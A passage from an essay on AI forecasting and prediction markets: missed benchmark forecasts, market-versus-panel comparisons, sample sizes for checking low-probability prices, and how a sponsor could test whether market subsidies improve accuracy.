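| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd's own) | 94% by September | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd's own) | 53% a year early | Todd |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July | Todd |

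Todd blames two mistakes. He assumed in his forecasts that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly slow down again. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A move from 2% to 4% is the same size of advance as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb quickly.

The most striking miss was on the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). AI seems to have solved one in September, according to Todd, who had given a 7% chance of that happening by the end of 2027. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 had expected it to take until about 2054.

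The forecasting record suggests that traders could all be estimating too low at the same time. The published range doesn't cover that error because it only describes how well the market measures their beliefs. But doubling every price on AI risk because of this record would be a mistake. Most of the misses concern what AI can do, and the sample question also depends on what attackers and defenders do with it. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

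### Markets against panels

The International Mathematical Olympiad offers only weak evidence that markets forecast better than panels. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2022, the institute's superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and its experts 8.6%. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* stood at 51% in May 2025, but by then its traders had seen almost three more years of AI progress than the panel.

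A real-money market on the same subject looks much worse. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* shows a Polymarket contract with $1 million in volume and 929 traders, where YES was selling for 0.1 cents, apparently even after the July result. The contract's rules relied on two named prize bodies rather than on announcements by the labs. The traders may have read those rules correctly even if the price was no useful guide to AI, so comparing the markets' accuracy requires first checking that their questions match.

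Steinhardt came closer to a fair comparison in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), which evaluates several groups' forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores. The unpaid crowd on Metaculus did best, about level with Steinhardt. The institute's AI experts came next, then its superforecasters, and then Hypermind's paid forecasters, even though their forecasts were a month newer than Metaculus's. With only two benchmarks, this is weak evidence against paying. The institute's panel also hadn't forecast 2023, so Steinhardt judged it by its 2024 forecasts.

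A commenter who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the institute's tournament stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. So at least one contestant had the information that would have corrected the forecast, but a duty of confidentiality kept them from using it.

Asterisk couldn't compare Kalshi and Polymarket with Manifold or Metaculus because too few of their questions overlapped. It concluded that the large exchanges have not demonstrated better accuracy than earlier forecasting methods. A sponsor could help settle this for AI by giving a panel and the market identical questions and recording both forecasts on the same days.

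### Why a 5% price is hard to check

Suppose a sponsor wants to know whether contracts priced at 5 cents really pay out 5% of the time, or whether the true figure is 10%. The number of independent questions needed is about

[(1.645√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(q(1 − q))) / (q − p)]²,

where p is 5% and q is 10%. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the error if it exists. The answer is about 150 questions, of which 7 or 8 should resolve YES if the prices are right and 15 if the true chance is 10%.

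| Price | True frequency | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 29 |
| 5% | 10% | 150 |
| 1% | 2% | 790 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,000 |

The 600 questions in the previous section were for the harder task of deciding which of two forecasters is better when one always says 5% and the other 10%. Their squared errors are equal if events happen 7.5% of the time, so the test has to detect a gap of 2.5 points instead of 5. Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed.

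The outcomes of AI questions are far from independent, which makes the problem worse. If the average correlation between the outcomes of 150 questions is only 0.05, they provide as much information as about 18 independent questions. A sponsor with 150 resolved contracts on AI incidents could easily have learned mainly that AI progressed faster than expected in one year.

Large errors are easier to catch. If 5-cent contracts paid out 25% of the time, about 20 independent questions would usually reveal it. But accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't establish accuracy on questions about rare events. In the institute's tournament, forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

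### Testing whether the subsidy worked

A sponsor needs to know whether the money added information to the price. Depth and volume show only that people responded to the money. The accidental rewards on Polymarket's Jesus market, for example, produced plenty of both on a question with no new evidence.

One sign of a trustworthy price is that it moves before news comes out. Suppose the sample question trades at 5 cents a week before an evaluator publishes its results, at 8 cents the evening before, and at 12 cents afterwards. Traders anticipated three of the seven cents, or 43% of the change. The sponsor should list the scheduled announcements in advance, including the dull ones, because anyone looking back can find a few lucky price changes. If the price often moves without news and returns to its old level within days, the subsidy is probably paying for noise. If traders anticipate a very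 high share of the change, someone with early access to the results may be trading on them.

The sponsor can also record a weekly AI forecast made without access to the price, and watch which one moves when the two disagree. If the AI forecast later moves towards the price, traders probably knew something first. If the price usually follows the AI forecast, the sponsor could have had the same information for $8. This test works before the question resolves, so it suits a contract that runs until 2032. On questions that do resolve, the market should score better than the AI forecast, which is a demanding standard now that the best bots match professionals in Wilson's results.

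The strongest test of whether a subsidy improves accuracy is a randomised trial. The sponsor would write several hundred similar questions, choose at random which to subsidise, and compare the two groups' accuracy at the same intervals before resolution. Without random assignment, the sponsor will tend to subsidise questions that already interest people, and might mistake the effect of public attention for the effect of the subsidy.

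Such a trial is expensive if it compares raw scores, because luck and the difficulty of each question swamp the effect. Suppose a subsidy improves the squared error by 0.02 on average, while scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.2. Detecting the improvement would take about 1,240 questions in each group. If the researchers instead measure how far each market beats the AI forecast on the same question, much of that variation cancels. With a standard deviation of 0.08, they need about 200 questions in each group. (The effect and both standard deviations are invented.)

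An LMSR that opens at 50% with b set to $1,000 can lose at most $693, so subsidising 200 questions would cost up to about $139,000. The questions should settle within months and needn't be about catastrophes. The subsidised questions might draw traders away from the others, which would make the subsidy look more effective than it is. The researchers could check for this by comparing the unsubsidised group with similar questions outside the trial.

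The experiment that randomly moved the prices of 817 Manifold markets shows that a trial of this size is feasible. Polymarket's new institute might be able to host one. *Polymarket launches institute to fund independent academic research on prediction markets* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the institute's research fellows will get expanded access to trading data, may not trade while involved, and can publish results that reflect badly on the company. Each fellow's $10,000 grant would cover only 14 of the 200 subsidies, so an outside sponsor would have to pay for the rest.
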